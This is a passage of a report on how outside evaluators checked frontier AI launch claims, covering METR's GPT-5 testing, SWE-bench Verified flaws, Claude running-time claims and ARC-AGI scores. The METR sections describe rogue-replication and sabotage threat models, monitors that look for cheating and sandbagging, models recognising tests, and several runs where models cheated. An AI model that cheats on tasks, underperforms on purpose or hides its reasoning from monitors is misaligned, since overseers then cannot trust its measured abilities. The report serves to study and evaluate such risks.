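Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether the test required the model to plan and reason or only to recall facts. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the dangerous details removed, which would reveal little of the test.

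None of the three reports fully described how the company had tried to get the best performance from its model. This omission matters more in a safety test than in a launch claim, because a weak set-up makes a model look safer than it is. The reports also did not specify what combination of results would have changed the company's conclusion about the risk, although Anthropic did give thresholds for individual tests.

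## GPT-5: an outside report published on release day

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about four weeks after Grok 4. The same day, METR published a report on whether GPT-5, or the models likely to follow it, could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. OpenAI had let METR test the model before its release, so the testing delay for long software tasks was zero.

### OpenAI's launch claims

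OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) gives these scores, all at high reasoning effort:

| Benchmark and setting | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, no tools | Competition mathematics | 94.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 477 of the 500 tasks | Software repairs | 74.9% |
| Aider Polyglot | Programming in several languages | 88% |
| MMMU | Questions that include images | 84.2% |
| HealthBench Hard | Health questions, marked on doctors' criteria | 46.2% |
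| GPQA, GPT-5 Pro without tools | Science | 88.4% |

The name GPT-5 covers several models. ChatGPT has a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. GPT-5 Pro, which came with the Pro subscription, reasons for longer. OpenAI described high reasoning effort as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience, so someone whose question went to the fast model could not expect the scores in the table.

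Leaving out 23 of the SWE-bench tasks made little difference to GPT-5's score. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the other 477 tasks, or 74.9%. It would have scored 71% on the full set if it had failed all the missing tasks and 76% if it had solved them all.

Epoch AI measured 86% on GPQA Diamond for the ordinary GPT-5, which is consistent with OpenAI's 88.4% for the Pro version. At release, Epoch AI also ranked GPT-5 first among the 136 models it tracked. In 2026, GPT-5 was tied for 71st of 242.

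Some of OpenAI's other claims relied on its own data, so outsiders could not check them. OpenAI said that when GPT-5 reasoned and could search the web, its answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. It also reported that, in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, 2.1% of GPT-5's responses were deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's. On an internal test of work from more than 40 occupations, OpenAI found that GPT-5 did as well as experts or better in about half the cases.

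### METR's tests before the release

According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received its first checkpoint, a saved version of the unfinished model, on 10 July. It worked on the evaluation for three weeks and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. Sato, who works at METR, later clarified on the forum LessWrong that METR tested only GPT-5 Thinking.

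OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning and answers to the "assurance checklist", neither of which customers get. The checklist covered facts that METR could not observe, such as how OpenAI had trained the model.

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 137 minutes, compared with about 90 minutes for o3. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes for the GPT-5 measurement. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 26 minutes.

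These two horizons also give a rough idea of how long a task GPT-5 could do more reliably. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) rearranges the time-horizon curve to give the task length t at which a model succeeds with probability p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is again the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. With h = 137 minutes, p = 0.8 and t = 26 minutes, β is about 0.83. For p = 0.9, t is then about ten minutes. If the curve holds for short tasks, GPT-5 would succeed at least 90% of the time only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

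METR's first estimate of GPT-5's horizon was probably too low. In January 2026 METR raised it by 55%, to 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480, using a larger and partly corrected set of tasks. The new estimate was still within the original interval. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, and Epoch AI now lists the horizon as 203 minutes.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November

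METR repeated the exercise for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first access | 10 July | 4 November |
| Length of the evaluation | Three weeks | Two weeks |
| Early results or draft sent to OpenAI | 1 August | 14 November |
| Release and METR's report | 7 August | 19 November |
| 50% time horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes |
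| Confidence interval | 68–281 minutes | 75–350 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 26 minutes | About 30 minutes |

The second evaluation was more rushed than its two-week length suggests. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected most of its published results after that notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

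METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5. The two models' intervals overlap almost completely, but they share much of that uncertainty because it comes from the choice of tasks. METR's other evidence also suggested a small improvement. Both models failed all five attempts at each of two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, although GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got noticeably further in one attempt.

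### From a time horizon to a conclusion about catastrophe

A model's time horizon is not enough to judge whether it is dangerous. METR therefore looked for two abilities that it thinks an AI system would probably need to take over from people. One is speeding up AI researchers' work more than tenfold. The other is "rogue replication", in which a system acquires the resources to run independently and evades attempts to shut it down. For GPT-5, METR also considered whether the model could sabotage an AI company from within.

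METR concluded that neither GPT-5 nor further incremental development of similar models was likely to pose these risks. It defined incremental development as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no risky change in the model's design or in what OpenAI allowed it to do. METR considered future models because a company can use a model internally, and someone can steal it, before its public release.

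METR's November report gives the argument in more detail. METR checked that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fitted the trend in time horizons, then projected the trend to April 2026, about five months ahead. It added two months in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release. Over those seven months, a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes would grow to five hours and 24 minutes if horizons doubled every seven months, and to about nine hours if they doubled every four. METR allowed for uncertainty in the growth rate and the starting point, took a value near the top of the resulting range, and got 13 hours and 25 minutes. It judged that most other projection methods would give less than 20 hours.

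METR then argued that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still fall short of both dangerous abilities. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do nearly all of the engineering with very little supervision. If people still spend 10% of the original working time on checking, the work can go at most ten times as fast, and at 20% the limit falls to five times. METR expected that understanding and correcting a model's code would take more than 10% of the original time in at least some areas. It thought rogue replication would require a model to work reliably while people tried to stop it, which is harder than completing a well-defined software task.

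METR supported this step with evidence that AI agents do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In a METR experiment that randomly allowed or forbade AI tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the tools, although they thought they were working faster. But the programmers used early 2025 models with horizons of about an hour, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model with a 20-hour horizon.

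Later measurements do not clearly confirm or contradict the projection. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 at about 11.3 hours, with an interval of five to 40 hours. That fits the November projection, but it counts every attempt in which the model cheated as a failure. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, so the measure central to its argument had become unreliable within about seven months. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

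### Cheating and deliberate underperformance

METR used an AI monitor to search GPT-5's reasoning for cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is, and for deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", which can make it look less capable. The monitor found cheating, and its results helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging.

Separate METR research partly supported this method. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for a monitor to detect that it had used the clue.

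METR published more detail about the checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and people confirmed 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the time horizon from about three hours and 48 minutes to the headline figure of two hours and 42 minutes. METR also found seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised the horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28%, more than the 18% gap between the two models' headline figures. If METR had also allowed cheating, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon would have been about five hours and 15 minutes, nearly twice its headline figure.

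METR used a monitor to check 81 records of GPT-5's reasoning for sandbagging. The monitor flagged seven, but people judged all of them to be false alarms. It had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, so it could have missed real ones. Both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also sometimes used odd language, such as "code illusions" for a solution that might be invalid, which makes their reasoning harder to follow.

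A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform on it. METR wrote in November that previous models had shown "significant evaluation awareness", and it expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise METR's tasks fairly easily. METR found no evidence that the model had used this knowledge to underperform, but acknowledged that the model might have done so without leaving evidence. METR therefore also relied on OpenAI's assurances and on the agreement between its results and other benchmarks.

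### OpenAI's right to review the report

METR did both evaluations under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its reports. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

Sato listed what METR had removed from the GPT-5 report: details and exact wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report of 1 August. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions.

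METR told readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight or accountability". OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish only the parts based on access that had since become public.

The time horizon does not depend much on OpenAI's approval, because METR could measure the released model again and did. The conclusion about catastrophe depends on OpenAI much more, and in November METR published a summary of the assurances behind that conclusion. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

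There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed a warning about GPT-5, and METR's account of the review suggests it did not. But if there had been a warning, readers could not have relied on seeing it. Pressure on evaluators can also be less direct. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms, so an evaluator that wants access to the next model may avoid findings that would upset them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes agreeing on access to systems, information and staff before a review begins, which would make it harder for a developer to restrict access after a worrying discovery. It also warns that giving the developer too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the evaluator's independence.

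OpenAI and METR used the same arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, including the approval requirement and the disclaimer. METR has defended the arrangement as a way to develop outside testing without the friction of formal oversight.

### The Erdős problems

OpenAI staff made another claim about GPT-5 in October 2025, and an outsider corrected it within about a day without special access. The claim concerned problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which remain unsolved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a list of them online and marks each as open or solved.

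The mathematician Sawhney had asked ChatGPT about one of the open problems and learned that someone had already published a solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke's post on the work described the ten problems as "listed as open".

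Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) reports that Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which Bloom had listed as open because he did not know of those papers. Weil deleted the post.

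Bloom could correct the claim quickly, without needing to run the model, because he knew what "open" meant on his own list and anyone could look up the papers. Finding forgotten solutions was still useful. Scientific American reports that AI tools have helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column since that October, mostly by searching the literature.

AI systems have since produced new solutions as well. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes how Neel Somani used the model to solve problem 281. The mathematician Terence Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, but warned that failures rarely get published. In a database of attempts at Erdős problems, the success rate was 1% to 2%.

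Bloom later helped Epoch AI build the benchmark of unsolved Erdős problems described earlier. He chose 68 of the 652 problems open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that a model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A model that finds an argument in an old paper must still turn it into a proof that Lean accepts. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

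### Ten months of published results

By June 2026 outsiders had published many more results for GPT-5 than OpenAI had. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) built a database of results from leaderboards, papers and companies' own reports. It held 213 results for GPT-5, compared with an average of about 18 per model. The GPT-5 results came from 19 organisations and covered 118 benchmarks. OpenAI had reported 27 of the results, or 13%.

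Most of the GPT-5 results came with too little information for anyone to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result reported two basic settings, the temperature and the maximum output length. At least one was missing from 202 of the 213 results (95%). The other 11 may also lack important details, because the check did not cover reasoning effort.

The missing settings make disagreements hard to resolve. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, the set of mathematics problems DeepSeek had used to promote R1. Reuel and colleagues think differences in set-up probably caused the gap. Some of the testers may also have used different models or effort levels under the GPT-5 name.

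The database is also incomplete. It lists FrontierMath as a benchmark for which only OpenAI had reported a GPT-5 score, although Epoch AI had published its own results in October 2025. Reuel and colleagues caution that they did not collect every public result, so the true share from outsiders could be higher or lower than 87%.

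## Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5: claims about coding and hours of unattended work

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. At each launch, the company said the new model was the best in the world at coding. As evidence, it cited scores on SWE-bench Verified and reports that Opus 4 had worked on its own for about seven hours and Sonnet 4.5 for more than 30. Outsiders could rerun the benchmark, but the hours were harder to check because they came from particular projects rather than a repeatable test.

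### Anthropic's benchmark scores

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports a score of 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified for Opus 4. Sonnet 4, released the same day at a fifth of the price, scored 72.7%.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that the model scored 77.2%, averaged over ten runs of all 500 tasks. The model had a command line, a file editor and up to 200,000 tokens for thinking. Anthropic also added an instruction to the prompt to use tools "ideally more than 100 times" and to write its own tests before starting on the problem. A version with a million-token context window scored 78.2%, but Anthropic led with the lower figure because the million-token version had been implicated in recent faults in its service.

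A second score, 82.0%, took more computing because the model made several attempts at each task in parallel. Anthropic discarded attempts that broke the project's existing tests, and a separate scoring model chose the best remaining one.

Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, 4.7 points above Opus 4, or about 24 more tasks. Anthropic turned reasoning off for the Claude 4 scores, so some of the gain may come from the extra thinking.

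### Seven hours and 30 hours

The seven-hour figure came from Rakuten, a Japanese company with early access to Opus 4. Anthropic said the model had worked independently for that long on a demanding refactor of open-source code (a reorganisation that doesn't change what the program does). Fortune (2025) quoted a Rakuten manager as saying Opus 4 "coded autonomously for nearly seven hours", an example Anthropic had supplied.

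Anthropic said it had observed Sonnet 4.5 "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". Fortune (2025) reported that the model had built an entire software application in that time with minimal oversight. Anthropic also quoted a customer who credited the model with "30+ hours of autonomous coding".

Sonnet 4.5's 30 hours and Opus 4's seven come from different projects, and Opus 4 may have stopped after seven hours because it had finished. Fortune's September article presented the 30 hours as a big improvement, but the two figures do not show that Sonnet 4.5 could keep going four times as long on the same job.

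METR's time horizons for these models are far shorter. *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, lists them as 80 minutes for Opus 4 and 113 minutes for Sonnet 4.5. METR (2026) says such estimates are usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, so Sonnet 4.5's true horizon could be between just under one hour and nearly four, and even the upper end is far below 30 hours.

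One commenter in the LessWrong discussion said the mismatch had lowered their trust in Anthropic's publicity. They pointed out that anyone could make a much older model work "continuously" for 30 hours by slowing it down. That is a good reason not to use running time as a measure of ability, but it does not show that Anthropic's report was false. The two numbers measure different things:

| | Running time | 50% time horizon |
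|---|---|---|
| Whose time | The model's | A skilled person's |
| Tasks | One project, chosen by the company or a customer | More than a hundred, the same for every model |
| Judge of success | The company or the customer | Mostly automatic scoring |
| Failed attempts | Not reported | Counted |

How long a model runs depends partly on how fast it writes and how long it waits for programs to finish. A long run can also consist of many short tasks. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row as one-hour tasks, not as a 1,000-hour task. A refactor that makes a similar change in hundreds of files could likewise keep a model busy for seven hours without a single step that would take a person 80 minutes. Anthropic's announcement gives too little detail to tell whether Rakuten's project was like this.

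The application that Sonnet 4.5 built may have been a harder case, with interdependent parts. Suppose it would have taken a skilled person 30 hours. On METR's curve, a model with a 113-minute horizon and the steepness estimated earlier for GPT-5 (β = 0.83) would succeed at such a task about 9% of the time. If Anthropic and its customers had tried ten such projects, the chance of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.91^10, or about 61%. A single reported success is therefore consistent with a horizon under two hours. The same calculation gives Opus 4 about a 20% chance on a seven-hour task. These figures are rough because Anthropic's models may have a different β and METR does not trust its measurements above 16 hours.

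Time horizons also vary widely by type of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software tasks, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. It estimated Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### Testing the running-time claim

To check the 30-hour claim, an outsider would need the instructions and starting code the model received, a full log of the run, and a record of every time a person stepped in. They would also need the finished application, to see whether it worked, and the number of similar attempts that had failed. To compare the result with METR's measure, they would need an estimate of how long the project would take a skilled programmer.

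A stronger test would give Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 the same large projects in the same scaffold. Programmers who did not know which model had written the code could then grade it at fixed points, such as after two, seven and 30 hours. If Sonnet 4.5's work kept getting better after Opus 4's had stopped improving, that would be good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 can work productively for longer.

Grading the output matters because a long run can be a sign of failure. In tests of GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 in August 2025, SWE-bench (2025) found that agents "succeed fast, but fail slowly". Most models that solved a task did so in fewer than 50 steps, while agents that had not found a solution tended to continue until they reached a limit. GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps, and Sonnet 4 stopped gaining at around 100. Those tasks were much smaller than a whole application, but they show that hours of activity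 alone are not evidence of progress.

Rakuten's account is only partly independent evidence. Rakuten did not make the model, but it was an early tester reporting on its own project, and Anthropic chose to publicise the result. In the launch post for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic explains its benchmark settings in detail but does not describe how the 30-hour run worked.

### What SWE-bench Verified measures

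The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs tests that failed on the old code, to check that the issue is resolved, and tests that passed on it, to check that the change has not broken anything else.

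OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable subset of the original SWE-bench. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped select the tasks, and three of them checked each task for unclear instructions and unfair tests.

Most of the tasks are short. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, by a company that runs its own tests of AI models, sorts them by the time a person would need:

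| Time for a person | Tasks | Solved by Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 83% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 67% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 31% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% |

A person could finish 91% of the benchmark tasks within an hour, and only three come close to the length of the projects in Anthropic's running-time claims. A high score shows that a model is good at small repairs, so the scores and the running-time claims provide little support for each other.

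### Independent reruns

To compare models fairly, the SWE-bench team runs all of them in the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. The team says it does not tune this set-up to raise scores. Each task has a limit of 250 steps and $3.

*SWE-ABS* (2026), a study of the benchmark's tests, reproduces the results, listing Opus 4 at 67.6% in an entry dated 2 August and Sonnet 4.5 at 70.6% in an entry dated 29 September, the day of its release. Vals AI used the same scaffold and got 70.0% for Sonnet 4.5.

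Researchers led from Princeton University tested Opus 4 on a random subset of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It solved 50% of them with a scaffold designed for software work and 34% with a general-purpose one (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). The leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page later listed Sonnet 4.5 at 68%, or 72% with high reasoning effort.

| Tester | Tasks | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
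|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one attempt | 500 | 72.5% | 77.2% |
| Anthropic, best of several attempts | 500 | – | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench | 500 | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| Vals AI | 500 | – | 70.0% |
| *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | 50 | 34–50% | 68–72% |

The Princeton scores are the least precise. With only 50 tasks, the standard error is about seven points, and repeated runs can differ widely. Opus 4.1 scored 54% in the original paper, and the leaderboard later listed it at 61%, the average of two runs 14 points apart. A small subset saves money. Running Opus 4 on the 50 tasks with the software scaffold cost about $1,330, before any discount for reusing stored text.

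On the full set, outsiders' scores were five points below Anthropic's for Opus 4 and about seven below for Sonnet 4.5. These gaps are unsurprising, since Anthropic gave its models a file editor as well as a command line, and gave Sonnet 4.5 a prompt written for the test.

Anthropic's claim to have the best coding model held up better than its exact scores. In August 2025, SWE-bench called Opus 4 "still unbeaten" after testing GPT-5, which was about level with the cheaper Sonnet 4. In the developers' own figures, GPT-5 had led Opus 4 by 74.9% to 72.5%. However, SWE-bench ran GPT-5 at medium effort, while OpenAI's figure was for high effort. In the list that *SWE-ABS* reproduces, the only models above Sonnet 4.5 came out after it, in November and December.

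### Two changes in February 2026

On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its own version of the test, changing the scaffold and the test machines and raising the token limit. When it reran important models, the same models scored significantly higher, so its earlier results had understated what they could do.

Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. It cuts the model off from the internet and deletes the later history of each project so that the model cannot look up the human programmers' fix.

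Eleven days after Epoch AI's upgrade, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

To look for faulty tests, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them:

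- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the issue did not mention. One task asked for a way to read type information from Python code, but the tests also expected a function called "get_annotation". A correct solution that used any other name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One issue described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the human programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three.
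- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% were flawed. The real share could be higher than 16%, because OpenAI did not check the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 84%. By September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in Vals AI's runs. It failed only 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82, unless someone had since repaired the tests. Newer models may be better at guessing what a project's programmers would have done, or they may remember what the programmers actually did.

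OpenAI found direct evidence that models had memorized parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option that the issue did not mention, and the model's reasoning included information about that option from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

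OpenAI did not test Opus 4 or Sonnet 4.5 with these questions, so it is unclear how much contamination raised their scores. The faulty tests would have lowered them. OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop a benchmark on which Anthropic often led, but it had created the benchmark, and some of its strongest evidence was about its own model. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In a later post, OpenAI reported similar flaws in another coding benchmark and noted that better models have made such flaws easier to find.

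The tests can also be too easy to pass. *SWE-ABS* added stronger tests to catch wrong solutions that the original ones had missed. Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 70.6% to 54.4% and Opus 4's from 67.6% to 50.6%, so about a quarter of the solutions that had passed now failed. Some of the new tests could be too strict. The ranking hardly changed, with Sonnet 4.5 still fourth and Opus 4 still sixth, so the benchmark seems to have ranked these models better than it measured how much of the work they could do.

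### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, ignore a project's conventions or cause problems elsewhere in the codebase. In an open-source project, a maintainer reviews each proposed change, called a pull request (PR), before merging it into the main version. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares SWE-bench's tests with this kind of review.

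METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects and paid them by the hour. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, including Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, for 95 of the 500 tasks. They did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted each change or asked for improvements and gave a reason.

METR also mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so even good code often fails a review. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

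After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes only had poor style, but others did not fix the original problem or broke other parts of the program.

In the study, Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work because many of the additional solutions were badly written. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the benchmark does not score. GPT-5's code quality was substantially lower than that of Anthropic's models.

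METR converted the results into time horizons as well:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons are less reliable than METR's usual ones because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks. METR trusts the large gap between the columns but not the exact numbers. The differences between models in the last column are too small to mean much.

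The models had some disadvantages in this comparison. They got one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after a reviewer's comments, and nobody had told them to follow each project's style. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. METR also took the changes from Epoch AI's runs before the February upgrade, which used a weaker scaffold. But it asked the maintainers not to reject changes for lacking tests of their own, which favoured the models.

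The automatic tests rarely made the opposite error of rejecting a valid solution. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 tasks and found this error in only one. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had picked out the tasks that o3 struggled with, and METR's small sample came from only three projects.

### METR's trial with programmers

METR had measured usefulness more directly in the 2025 trial mentioned earlier, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. The trial covered 16 open-source developers and 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The result surprised METR, partly because the best models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR now says its code-review study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, because developers who use AI may have to fix its code even when it passes the tests.

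The trial was small, and its participants knew their projects so well that an assistant could help them less than it could help a newcomer. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result does not apply directly to Opus 4 or Sonnet 4.5.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new participants about 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to join and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help. METR therefore considered the new estimates unreliable and probably too low.

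## Four frontier releases in five weeks at the end of 2025

Between 6 November and 11 December 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Outsiders published some benchmark scores within a day or two of a release. METR took 13 to 77 days to publish its time horizons, and published the one for GPT-5.2 a day before OpenAI released a newer model.

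### Launch claims and first checks

Kimi K2 Thinking was the only open-weight model of the four. In launch text quoted by Willison (2025) in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot claimed records on Humanity's Last Exam and on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Moonshot also said the model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without losing track of its task. Artificial Analysis (2025) dated its own results 7 November, one day after the release.

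The LessWrong review *Kimi K2 Thinking* contrasts Moonshot's score of 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam with an outside score of 23.9% from 9 November. The most likely reason for the gap is tool use. Moonshot had built the model to use tools while reasoning, and tools had added 13 points to Grok 4's score on the same exam.

Google claimed that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, about twice Grok 4's score in July. Anthropic again emphasized coding, claiming that Opus 4.5 scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified.

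OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gave the most prominence to GDPval, OpenAI's own test of work from 44 occupations. Expert judges compared the model's spreadsheets, presentations and other products with those of professionals. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of the comparisons and clearly won 49.8%. OpenAI ran its other tests at the highest reasoning effort and warned that ChatGPT's output might differ slightly.

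On release day, Willison noted that the main results for GPT-5.2 were OpenAI's own. The ARC-AGI scores were an exception. OpenAI's launch table already marked them "Verified", so ARC Prize must have had the model early. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, collected other outside results soon afterwards:

| Test | OpenAI's score for GPT-5.2 | Outside score | Outside tester |
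|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | 52.9% | ARC Prize |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.5% (no tools) | 31.4% | Artificial Analysis |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.0% | 71.8% | SWE-bench |

The SWE-bench team tested GPT-5.2 in its own simple scaffold at high effort, one level below the setting OpenAI used. Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.2% in the team's tests, both higher than GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval and found GPT-5.2 only slightly better than Opus 4.5.

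### ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2025

ARC-AGI-2 scores more than tripled in five months. The GPT-5.2 costs come from *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, and the Gemini 3 Pro costs come from Chollet and colleagues.

| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July | About 16% | $2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold | 54% | $31 |
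| GPT-5.2 Thinking, highest effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 |

Poetiq, an outside company, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points without changing the model. Its scaffold made the model produce a solution, check it and improve it in a loop, which cost nearly 40 times as much as using the model alone. GPT-5.2 Thinking then came within about a point of that score for $1.90.

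OpenAI's own comparison table shows GPT-5.1 at 17.6% and GPT-5.2 at 52.9%, but OpenAI ran GPT-5.1 at high effort and GPT-5.2 at a new, higher level. Some of the 35-point gain may therefore come from extra computing rather than a better model.

On the older ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.65 per puzzle. A year earlier, o3-preview had scored 87.5% at an estimated $4,560, about 390 times as much.

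These scores may partly reflect familiarity with the puzzles' format. ARC Prize gives models each grid as rows of digits, while people see coloured squares, usually with green for 3 and magenta for 6. The prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, but Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)" in its reasoning.

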